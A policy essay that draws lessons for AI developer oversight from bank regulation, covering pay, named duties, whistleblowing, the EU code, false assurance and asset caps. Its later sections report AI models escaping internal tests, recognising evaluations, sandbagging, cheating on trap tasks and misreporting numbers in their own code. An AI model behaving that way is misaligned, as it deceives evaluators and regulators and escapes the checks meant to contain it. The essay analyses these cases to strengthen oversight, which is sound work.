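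Making executives hold shares in their company is a popular alternative. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied how nearly 100 large American banks performed during the financial crisis. Banks whose chief executives' wealth had depended more closely on the share price before the crisis did no better, and by some measures did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger share of pay in cash bonuses, did no worse than others. The chief executives generally did not sell their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost very large sums.

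Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives probably took risks they wrongly believed would benefit shareholders. This counts against the theory that bankers knowingly wrecked their banks for bonuses. It does not show that pay is irrelevant, because banks and executives choose each other, and a confident executive may both want more shares and take more risks. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost a great deal in the collapse, but had already taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

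The finding is more worrying for AI than for banking. Since much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, an executive who thinks exactly like a shareholder will take too much risk even with perfect judgement. Developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so the problem extends well below executive level. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's stock-market listing will make it easier for its staff to sell too. Longer holding periods would keep staff exposed to later trouble at the company, but not to the harm it causes outsiders.

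In 2014 William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested that senior bankers receive much of their deferred pay as a kind of bond, which the bank would use to pay its fines. Managers who had done nothing wrong could lose money because of a colleague, so they would have a reason to question what their colleagues were doing. At an AI developer this would work only if the fines were large. A penalty of $400,000, the low estimate for California's case against OpenAI, would hardly be noticeable if it were divided among thousands of well-paid people.

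In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modelled how employers respond to rules that delay pay. They found that moderate delays reliably improve risk management only when managers have good job options elsewhere, and that very long delays backfire because employers change the rest of the contract. AI researchers have good options elsewhere, which favours a moderate rule. In October 2025 British regulators roughly halved the waiting period for the most senior bankers' bonuses, to four years.

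### Duties with a name attached

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in 2016. People need regulators' approval to hold the most important jobs, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can punish that manager if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

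The regime has produced few penalties. In its first case, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a recruit. Barclays cut £500,000 from his bonus, and he kept his job. A closer parallel to AI came in 2023, when a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready when the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed.

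In a survey for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure may be too high. The more useful effect may be that managers now know in advance which failures they will be held responsible for, and keep evidence that they tried to prevent them. The drawback is that some of this evidence will be paperwork written for a future investigator.

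AI developers have published much less about who does what. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, pieced together a typical developer's controls from companies' safety frameworks, other public documents and existing laws. They then used a method from safety engineering that checks whether every control has someone to operate it and information to act on. Four duties had no named owner:

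- keeping the rules on access to systems up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues allow that companies may have people responsible for these jobs whom they do not disclose. They consider the gap most striking for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which the law requires, so outsiders ought to be able to check who is responsible. They also found a named role that could let staff use a model temporarily before an audit was complete, but no named role that could withdraw that permission.

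Failing to name who is responsible for a decision matters most when people have to act quickly. If nobody knows who may pause a model, the person who sees the alert has to find out while the model is running. An employee also takes less personal risk by letting a test continue when nobody has clearly said that stopping it is part of the job. A published list of responsibilities would have made clear to everyone whose decision it was at OpenAI on 27 June, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision.

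The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, comes close to requiring such a list. Under it, developers of the most advanced models should make senior executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks. Another senior executive, with no responsibility for research or products, should support and monitor that work. A board committee or independent body should oversee the work, and someone such as a head of internal audit should check that it is adequate. All of them should get enough staff, money, information and computing power, which might have helped OpenAI's former superalignment team. Unlike the British regime, the code has no personal penalties.

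### Protecting people who speak up

Staff who know about a danger may keep quiet because they could lose their jobs, their friends at work or their shares. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

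Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to earned shares. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares away. The threat could still have kept people quiet, and outsiders would have struggled to notice it because the people who knew most had promised not to mention it. OpenAI was using the possibility of losing pay to discourage criticism, whereas bank regulators use it to discourage recklessness.

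California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They may also report breaches of SB 53. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

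The quarterly report to directors might have been useful at OpenAI, though the breach happened only weeks after the first sighting. The law's narrow coverage is a bigger weakness. An engineer who works on products and overhears something alarming may not count as safety staff. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The two employees who complained about monitoring before the July breach might have struggled to show that they reasonably expected harm on that scale. These provisions also don't protect employees who report to journalists.

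The European Commission has opened a different route, a secure inbox at its AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people with a professional connection to a developer can send reports there in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. This helps because an official who receives a vague warning usually needs to ask for details. But an employer might still guess who reported an incident, since only a few people may know about it. The experts who drafted the code thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and recommended a dedicated channel of this kind.

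### The EU code's test of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the code asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what this looks like. The comments below on how a supervisor could check each example are not part of the code.

1. **Leaders set the tone**, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff. A speech is easy to give, so supervisors would learn more from what executives said the last time the framework threatened to delay a release.
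2. **Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.** Two OpenAI employees did challenge their executives, so it is also worth asking how often a challenge changes a decision.
3. **Pay and independence discourage excessive risk-taking** and encourage unbiased assessments. Supervisors could check whether the people who assess a model lose money if its release slips. Where everyone owns shares, most of them probably do.
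4. **Anonymous surveys** find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework. Supervisors can track the answers over time, but should have someone outside the company run the survey.
5. **Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.** A small number of reports could mean that little goes wrong or that people are afraid. Following a few reports from beginning to end would be more revealing, and OpenAI's sightings in May would have been a good choice.
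6. **The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year** and makes the policy easy to find. This takes minutes to check and proves little.
7. **The company does not retaliate** against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The code counts bad appraisals and a hostile workplace as retaliation, as well as dismissal. Supervisors would need to look at what happened to people's careers after they spoke up.

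Developers do not have to meet all seven, because the code calls them examples. This leaves room for companies that work differently, but it also lets a company emphasise its policy document and say little about its surveys. Signing the code is also voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the code, and show its compliance in another way.

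The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists safety questions on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, but none on risk culture.

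*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents of their models escaping had occurred, how these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The question about changed practices is the most relevant to risk culture, because a company's response to a failure is good evidence of its habits.

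Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $1 billion. The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies may argue that it does not cover escapes during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

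Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would penalise a company mainly for its culture. A missed reporting deadline would be easier to prove than a poor risk culture. Culture is more likely to affect which companies the Commission examines and which remedies it orders.

### Can a company perform a good culture?

Critics argue that a government can order a company to publish a policy but cannot order its employees to care about risk. Supervisors share some of these doubts. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of their views, one compares culture to a "woolly mammoth" that is hard to define. Another says that supervisors struggle to describe a good culture, which frustrates firms and leads them to treat the subject as window-dressing. Another worry is that officials who talk about values will seem to impose their own morals and so lose legitimacy. Starling sells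 technology for managing culture risk, so it benefits from the view that culture matters but needs better measurement.

The criticism is strongest against methods that a company can rehearse for. Staff can learn the approved answers to a survey, and executives can learn to invite disagreement when a supervisor is in the room. DNB says that boards soon behave normally during its observations, but its main evidence is the impression of its own staff and a favourable remark by one chief executive. Its better defence is that it compares several kinds of evidence. Directors can behave well while they are observed, but they cannot rewrite the minutes of a meeting from two years ago, and a company would struggle to get hundreds of employees to tell the same false story.

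Other supervisors reply that they can watch incentives and behaviour without defining culture. One interviewee has mostly stopped using the word, reasoning that incentives drive behaviour and that repeated behaviour becomes the norm. Steven Maijoor, DNB's head of supervision, is also wary of focusing too much on culture and prefers to talk about behaviour and governance, according to Starling Insights. A former official of FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, looks at how a firm reacts when things go wrong, especially when its most successful people are responsible. An AI supervisor could look at how a developer reacted when a star researcher ignored a safety rule. This would be harder to fake than a values statement, because colleagues know what happened.

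This seems the most defensible version of culture supervision, because nobody can legislate an attitude but supervisors can examine the decisions that reveal one. Good conduct that starts as a performance can also become a habit. If executives have to explain every month why they overruled an alert, some will begin to overrule fewer, whatever they privately think. However, a supervisor could mistake a polished explanation for a careful decision, and would need technical colleagues to tell the difference.

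American bank regulators have been moving away from this kind of supervision. In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and not get distracted by processes and paperwork. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting most formal criticism of banks to practices that could cause material financial harm. One of the supervisors quoted by Starling complains that officials now dismiss non-financial risk as "the soft-stuff" even though poor risk culture was a root cause of the 2008 crisis.

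The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives some support to the retreat to a narrow financial focus, because its supervisors had concentrated heavily on processes. Credit Suisse counts against the retreat, because it failed despite meeting its capital requirements. The case for a narrow financial focus is much weaker for AI developers. OpenAI's breach did little damage to its finances, so an examiner looking only for financial harm would have had no reason to ask about the test.

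## False assurance: when a safeguard makes people less careful

False assurance occurs when people trust a safeguard more than its protection warrants and so relax other precautions. Structural measures seem especially likely to cause it because a fixed limit is easy to announce and believe in. Supervision can cause it too. For example, a clean report from an examiner who looked only at OpenAI's finances might have made people worry less about the company.

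### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument against a limit has four steps:

1. A visible limit lowers one risk. A compute cap, for example, lowers the risk from very large training runs.
2. People conclude that the total risk has fallen further than it has.
3. They relax other precautions. Managers spend less on monitoring, officials inspect less often, and staff assume that an alert is harmless.
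4. The lost precautions were worth more than the limit, so the total risk rises.

The second and third steps are claims about how people react and may be wrong in any particular case. The fourth depends on arithmetic. If the limit prevents a share s of potential accidents and vigilance prevents a share v of the rest, the remaining risk is (1 − s)(1 − v) of what it would be with no protection.

With no limit and vigilance v = 0.6, the remaining risk is 0.40. A limit with s = 0.5 would cut it to 0.20 if everyone stayed equally careful. But if vigilance fell to 0.1, the remaining risk would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is higher than with no limit. The break-even point is v = 0.2, where the remaining risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so this limit would increase risk only if vigilance fell by more than two thirds.

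If v₀ is the vigilance before the limit, the break-even vigilance is 1 − (1 − v₀)/(1 − s). When the limit is weak, a small loss of vigilance cancels its benefit. With s = 0.1 and v₀ = 0.6, for example, a fall in vigilance to about 0.56 is enough. But if s is larger than v₀, the limit reduces risk even if all vigilance disappears. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when a weak limit looks strong and the existing precautions are good. Developers currently have few outside supervisors whom a compute cap could make complacent, but a cap could still make their own staff less careful.

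The total is also 0.45 if the limit removes half of the dangers completely and does nothing about the other half. This may be closer to how people are misled in practice, because anyone who watches only the dangers that the limit covers sees a perfect record.

Some relaxation is sensible, because when a limit halves the number of potential accidents, each hour of monitoring prevents half as many. Suppose the work required for vigilance rises with the square of its level, and the best level for the company was 0.6 before the limit. With s = 0.5, the best level falls to 0.3 and the remaining risk is 0.35, still lower than the original 0.40. With s = 0.1, the best level is 0.54 and the remaining risk rises slightly, to about 0.41. Nobody has misjudged anything in that case; the company has accepted a little more risk in exchange for less work. Outsiders bear much of the extra risk but don't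 share in the saving.

OpenAI's July test may be an example of false assurance. Weaker safeguards on the models are reasonable if the test environment is sealed. But if the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June because they trusted the isolation, then the isolation made them less careful. Pressure to meet release dates could also explain why they let it continue.

### What banks did when a rule closed off one risk

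The closest test is the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010. It bars American banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity. Banks may still trade for customers, and they may hedge, which means taking positions that gain when their other business loses money.

Keppo and Korte (2018), in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, studied how banks reacted to the announcement of the rule, before they had to comply. According to *Full compliance?*, the researchers' VoxEU summary of an earlier version, they collected ten years of quarterly data on every bank holding company in the United States. They expected the rule to matter most to banks with large trading books (investments held for trading) and large investments outside banking, and compared how these banks and the others changed after July 2010.

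The affected banks cut their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34% more than other banks did. Hedge funds' assets were growing over the same period, so trading had probably not become less attractive in general.

However, the announcement did not reduce the affected banks' overall risk. One measure of this risk was the z-score, which is a bank's return on assets plus its ratio of capital to assets, divided by the volatility of its returns. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 9% and volatility of 2% scores 5, so its return would have to fall five standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. According to VoxEU, banks generally became safer after 2010, but the most affected banks improved no more than the others and possibly less. The published version found that the most affected banks made their asset returns riskier.

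Less hedging is part of the explanation. Suppose that a bank's lending profits have a standard deviation of 3 and its trading profits one of 2, with a correlation of −0.5 because some trades offset lending losses. The standard deviation of its total profits is √(9 + 4 − 6), or about 2.6. If the bank halves its trading but drops the trades that offset its lending, so that the correlation becomes zero, the standard deviation rises to √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, and the bank is riskier despite trading less. In the real data, the correlation between trading and lending returns rose at the most affected banks while it fell on average. A theoretical model in a 2015 presentation by Chung, Korte and colleagues, also called *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, predicted that the rule would raise banks' probability of default by 14% on average.

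Keppo and Korte interpret their results to mean that each bank aims for a certain level of risk and finds another source when a rule closes one off. An official who judged the banks by their shrinking trading books would therefore have thought them safer than they were. But the researchers did not measure whether managers or supervisors became less vigilant, and the banks that hedged less presumably did so knowingly. In terms of the formula, the study suggests that s was close to zero but does not measure v.

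Later evidence is more favourable to the rule. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) examined weekly trading profits at 13 American banks from January 2013 to June 2017. Before regulators finalised the rule, the banks' trading desks lost a lot when share prices fell, and afterwards this exposure disappeared. The estimated reduction was up to about $13 billion, roughly a quarter of the capital that the banks had to hold against trading losses. *Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue* (Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch, 2025) found that the trading profits of the 21 largest trading firms during the Covid-19 crisis were consistent with fees, commissions and wider margins on trades. Both are Federal Reserve studies, and the Federal Reserve helps to enforce the rule.

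These findings are compatible with Keppo and Korte's. Keppo and Korte's data end in 2013, before the final rule took effect, and cover the whole bank, whereas Falato and colleagues mainly measured trading.

Falato and colleagues also found that a duty to report detailed trading measures accounted for between half and two thirds of the fall in risk. Regulators phased the duty in over two and a half years, so the researchers could compare banks that were already reporting with banks that were not. On this evidence, the ban would have achieved much less without supervisors who could see the trades. Some risk still moved to where the rule did not apply. Banks that had to report took on more exposure to the dollar, which fits with the rule's exemption of some currency trading.

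There is less evidence about vigilance itself. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank Act* (Degl’Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023) studied 60 American bank holding companies from 2001 to 2016. After the Act, the share of bad loans at complex companies, such as those with large non-banking businesses, rose by 0.48 percentage points compared with the others, which is more than a third of the average level. The complex companies also wrote fewer protective conditions into their loans and kept a smaller share of the loans they arranged for groups of lenders, which gave them less reason to watch the borrowers. Their risk offices became weaker, as measured by the index that Ellul and Yerramilli had used to link strong risk offices with lower risk.

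This looks like the third step of the false-assurance argument, but the cause is uncertain. The Dodd-Frank Act also changed capital requirements and much else, so the results can't isolate the effect of a limit. Degl'Innocenti and colleagues think that complex banks still had an incentive to take excessive risks, and may have cut monitoring because it is expensive. Neither explanation requires anyone to have felt safer. The researchers also cite other studies that found banks' risk fell after the Act.

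### When the activity moves outside the rule

In Keppo and Korte's study, risk moved around inside each bank. It can also move to companies that the rule does not cover. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a rule that effectively constrains companies puts them at a disadvantage, so business shifts to companies just outside it.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report Goodhart wrote with other economists, develops the argument in an appendix. Regulated companies try to keep the business by setting up connected operations outside the regulatory boundary. Before 2007, banks did this through separate vehicles that held mortgage investments. When the market collapsed, many of the losses came back to the banks.

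In the report's older example, much British property lending in the early 1970s went through "fringe banks" that the main controls did not cover. These banks collapsed with the property market in 1973, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979. The report describes such problems as a side effect of any rule that works, and suggests that a supervisor who sees nobody trying to avoid a rule should wonder whether it is having any effect.

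Risky AI activity could move to at least four places. The first is inside the company, where a release rule does not apply. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and criticises, calls for companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". On a narrow reading, this would exclude the July breach, which came mainly from an unreleased model. The proposal does call for outside assessors to examine highly capable internal deployments periodically. Even so, a public register that covered only released models might show fewer incidents while companies moved their riskiest work to unreleased ones.

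Business could also go to foreign developers. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the large office development in London, because the losses would fall on other countries' banks. American regulators would not have the same reason for relief if a limit sent customers or researchers to an AI company abroad, because a model that escaped there could still attack American computers.

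Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Khan points out that the developer cannot observe incidents once the weights are public, so a duty to report incidents in effect exempts these models. Few reports could then mean either that little had gone wrong or that people had moved to models nobody was monitoring.

Companies may also stay just under a threshold, and the appendix notes that activity clusters there whenever a rule applies only above a certain size. Degl'Innocenti and colleagues cite research showing that American banks just below a size threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act slowed their growth to avoid crossing it. A little clustering can be a success, because a developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of training with 3 × 10²⁶ has used less computing power. It creates false assurance if officials treat everything below the threshold as safe.

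A limit can raise total risk even if nobody becomes less careful, because activity can move outside the rule. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a limit stops half of a risky activity and companies inside the rule keep v at 0.6. Those companies now contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If some of the stopped activity restarts in places where v is only 0.1, each unit of it is more than twice as dangerous as before. Total risk exceeds the original 0.40 if more than about 44% of the stopped activity moves this way. Nobody has a good estimate of the share that would move for AI, and it would differ a great deal between a compute cap and a release rule.

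The appendix recommends putting the boundary where few people can easily switch to something outside it. For AI, this favours limits on things with few substitutes, such as the most advanced chips, over limits on one way of offering a model. The appendix also suggests that a rule should constrain companies only when needed, so that they have less reason to escape it. The waiting period does this to some extent.

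### A promise that nobody outside could check

A company can also make a structural promise about itself. When OpenAI created its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). This committed a fixed share of computing power to safety research, whatever executives later wanted to do with the chips.

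*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got that share, citing half a dozen anonymous people who knew its work. They said OpenAI set the team's quarterly budgets far below the promised level, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

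OpenAI could have fallen short of the promise without clearly breaking it, because nobody had said how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a share of 1% or 2% in the first three years would have been on schedule. OpenAI disbanded the team when the promise had more than three years left to run.

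The wording also fixed the amount in July 2023, so the promise became less generous as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have equalled 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. An outsider who remembered only "20% for safety" would have thought the team was getting far more.

It is harder to show that the promise made anybody less careful. It may have persuaded researchers to join OpenAI, or made officials less likely to ask what the company was spending on safety, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Still, the promise was misleading for ten months. The public learned of the shortfall only from people who feared losing their jobs or shares, some of whom may have signed the agreements forbidding criticism of OpenAI.

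The company could easily have made the promise checkable by stating the number of chip-hours for each quarter, saying which chips it would use, and letting an auditor compare the total with the computers' records. The type of chip matters because an hour on an old chip provides less computation than an hour on a new one. The 20% promise shows why Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research would need the same kind of audit.

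### Clean reports and passed tests

Supervision can also reassure people falsely. Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory rating when it became large enough for stricter supervision, and Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until it failed. A safety team can falsely reassure outsiders too, because they know it exists but, as the superalignment case shows, may not know whether it has any computer chips.

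Official approval can add to the problem, because a weak test does more harm when people trust it. OpenAI wants CAISI, the government's testing body, to develop its evaluation methods in collaboration with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that if the companies in effect set the standards, their preferences would carry the credibility of a government judgement. Khan thinks this would be worse than a more modest body without that authority.

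Embedded evaluators may also create false assurance. According to thezvi, they have not had the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Readers who see the phrase "employee-like access" will probably assume that an evaluator who found no problems had looked everywhere. The evaluators could prevent this by publishing a list of what they asked to see and were refused.

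Tests are a larger worry because models are getting better at recognising them. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

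*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how a good test result can mislead. In its experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

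Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model. For a while the author thought Anthropic might have solved the problem and the grader had wrongly marked the few remaining attempts as cheating. The author then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The author spent a couple of days on a few tasks and calls the work very tentative.

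If models can recognise a safety test, a regulator that relies on it can greatly underestimate the danger. In the earlier example of 30 models a year, 3 of them dangerous, the test flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so about 2.4% of the models that passed were dangerous. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and always pass it. On average, 1.8 dangerous models and 24.3 safe ones pass, so about 6.9% of the models that pass are dangerous. The test is still useful, since 10% would be dangerous without it, but officials who relied on the old figure would underestimate the danger almost threefold.

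Recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies. The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, but many guessed wrongly what the test measured. Attempts succeeded 61% of the time when the model guessed correctly, and 23% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the result suggests that a company could waste effort on a fault that rarely occurs in use.

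Researchers also disagree about how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as those that did not, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model that notices a test is therefore not necessarily cheating on it, but evaluators cannot rule that out.

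*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model often said it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. This is a good precedent, because officials learn from a refusal that they know less than they hoped, whereas they might miss a caveat deep in a long report that passes the model. It only works if the evaluator is free to refuse and the developer can't quietly hire a less scrupulous one.

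A more routine remedy is to measure how easily models can recognise each test as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this, and regulators could require developers to publish its score next to every safety test result. Tests that models easily recognise would then count for less. Anthropic says it is making its tests more realistic by basing them on its own internal records, but that it also intends to keep using other kinds of evidence. OpenAI has found that a test realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so evaluators would have to keep replacing their tests.

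### Which failure is easier to see

A company that breaks a precise limit leaves evidence a journalist can understand, such as its electricity bills. The 20% promise was too vague to check this way.

When a company keeps to a limit but the danger moves elsewhere, the shift is hard to notice. Keppo and Korte needed ten years of accounts from every American bank holding company to find such a shift, and AI developers publish nothing comparable. The company can truthfully say that it complied, and the public may hear only about its compliance.

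A supervisor who has been fooled is also hard to spot, because their report on an unsafe company looks the same as a report on a safe one. Insiders usually know more than the public does, as Silicon Valley Bank's 31 confidential findings show, but confidentiality stops outsiders from correcting the supervisor's mistakes. An accident may be the first sign that anything was wrong. Breaking a well-written limit seems the easiest failure to see. The other two are hard enough to see that regulators should not wait for them to become obvious.

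Regulators could test directly for lost vigilance. Before a cap or a release rule took effect, a supervisor could plant harmless faults in a developer's systems, such as a fake alert or a test machine with an unexpected connection, and count how many the staff reported, then repeat the exercise a year later. If staff reported 60% of the faults before the limit and 10% afterwards, officials would have a measure of lost vigilance, which the studies of banks never provided. Staff might learn to recognise the drills, so the planted faults would have to be hard to distinguish from real ones.

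## Limits that are lifted when conduct improves

Drills with planted faults could also help a regulator decide when to lift a limit. A simple cap would hold risk down while supervisors judged whether the company had fixed its controls, and the company would earn the cap's removal by fixing them. American regulators have imposed caps like this on a bank and an aircraft maker, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried voluntary versions.

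The design has four parts: an event that triggers the limit, the limit itself, a test the company must pass before the limit ends, and someone who decides whether it has passed. After the July breach, for example, a law might have barred OpenAI from any training run larger than its largest so far. The bar would have stayed until a government agency found that OpenAI's staff had caught most planted faults for six months.

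Supervisors may need months to understand a company, and a cap on its growth protects the public in the meantime. A cap that ends when conduct improves also gives the company more reason to improve than a permanent one would. It hurts most when the company most wants to grow, whereas a regulator that sets a fine has to guess how much will hurt.

### Seven years at Wells Fargo

In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million over accounts its staff had opened without permission. Almost 17 months later, on 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said the order would stop the bank from expanding until it could do so safely, according to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025).

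Wells Fargo (2025) explained when the cap ended that the bank had to make its board more effective and improve its compliance and operational risk programmes. An independent third party also had to review the work. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats cites the Federal Reserve's original announcement that the bank would replace three directors by April 2018 and another by the end of the year.

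The Federal Reserve (2025) made its own assessment of Wells Fargo's governance and risk management before it announced the end of the bank's growth cap on 3 June 2025. On 30 May, its governors had voted unanimously to lift the cap, according to regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Other parts of the 2018 order stayed in force, so supervisors kept some control over the bank after giving up their strongest restriction.

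Wells Fargo's asset cap lasted seven years and four months, although managers had hoped it would be lifted in 2019. The bank initially expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018, but the cost grew as its rivals expanded. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed just below the cap. If Wells Fargo had grown half as fast as JPMorgan, it would have added nearly $600 billion of assets. At a return of 1% a year, those assets would have earned almost $6 billion in annual profit by the end of 2024. This estimate is rough, because JPMorgan also bought a failed bank in 2023 and the scandal might have slowed Wells Fargo's growth even without the cap.

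The cap also had a drawback for the public. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

Wells Fargo continued to harm customers after the cap began. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, though some of the misconduct dated from before 2018. The Democrats' letter also lists a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The cap limited how many people a badly run bank could reach, but it did not prevent the bank from mistreating its existing customers.

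The cap probably kept managers working on the repairs. Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) calls it an "unprecedented punishment", and lifting it was a major victory for Charlie Scharf, the chief executive. Wells Fargo gave each full-time employee a special award worth $2,000 on the day the cap was lifted. But Scharf had arrived in 2019 with a mandate to clean up the bank, and other regulators also had orders in force, so the cap deserves only part of the credit. It is too early to know whether the repairs will last now that the bank can grow.

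### Boeing's planes per month

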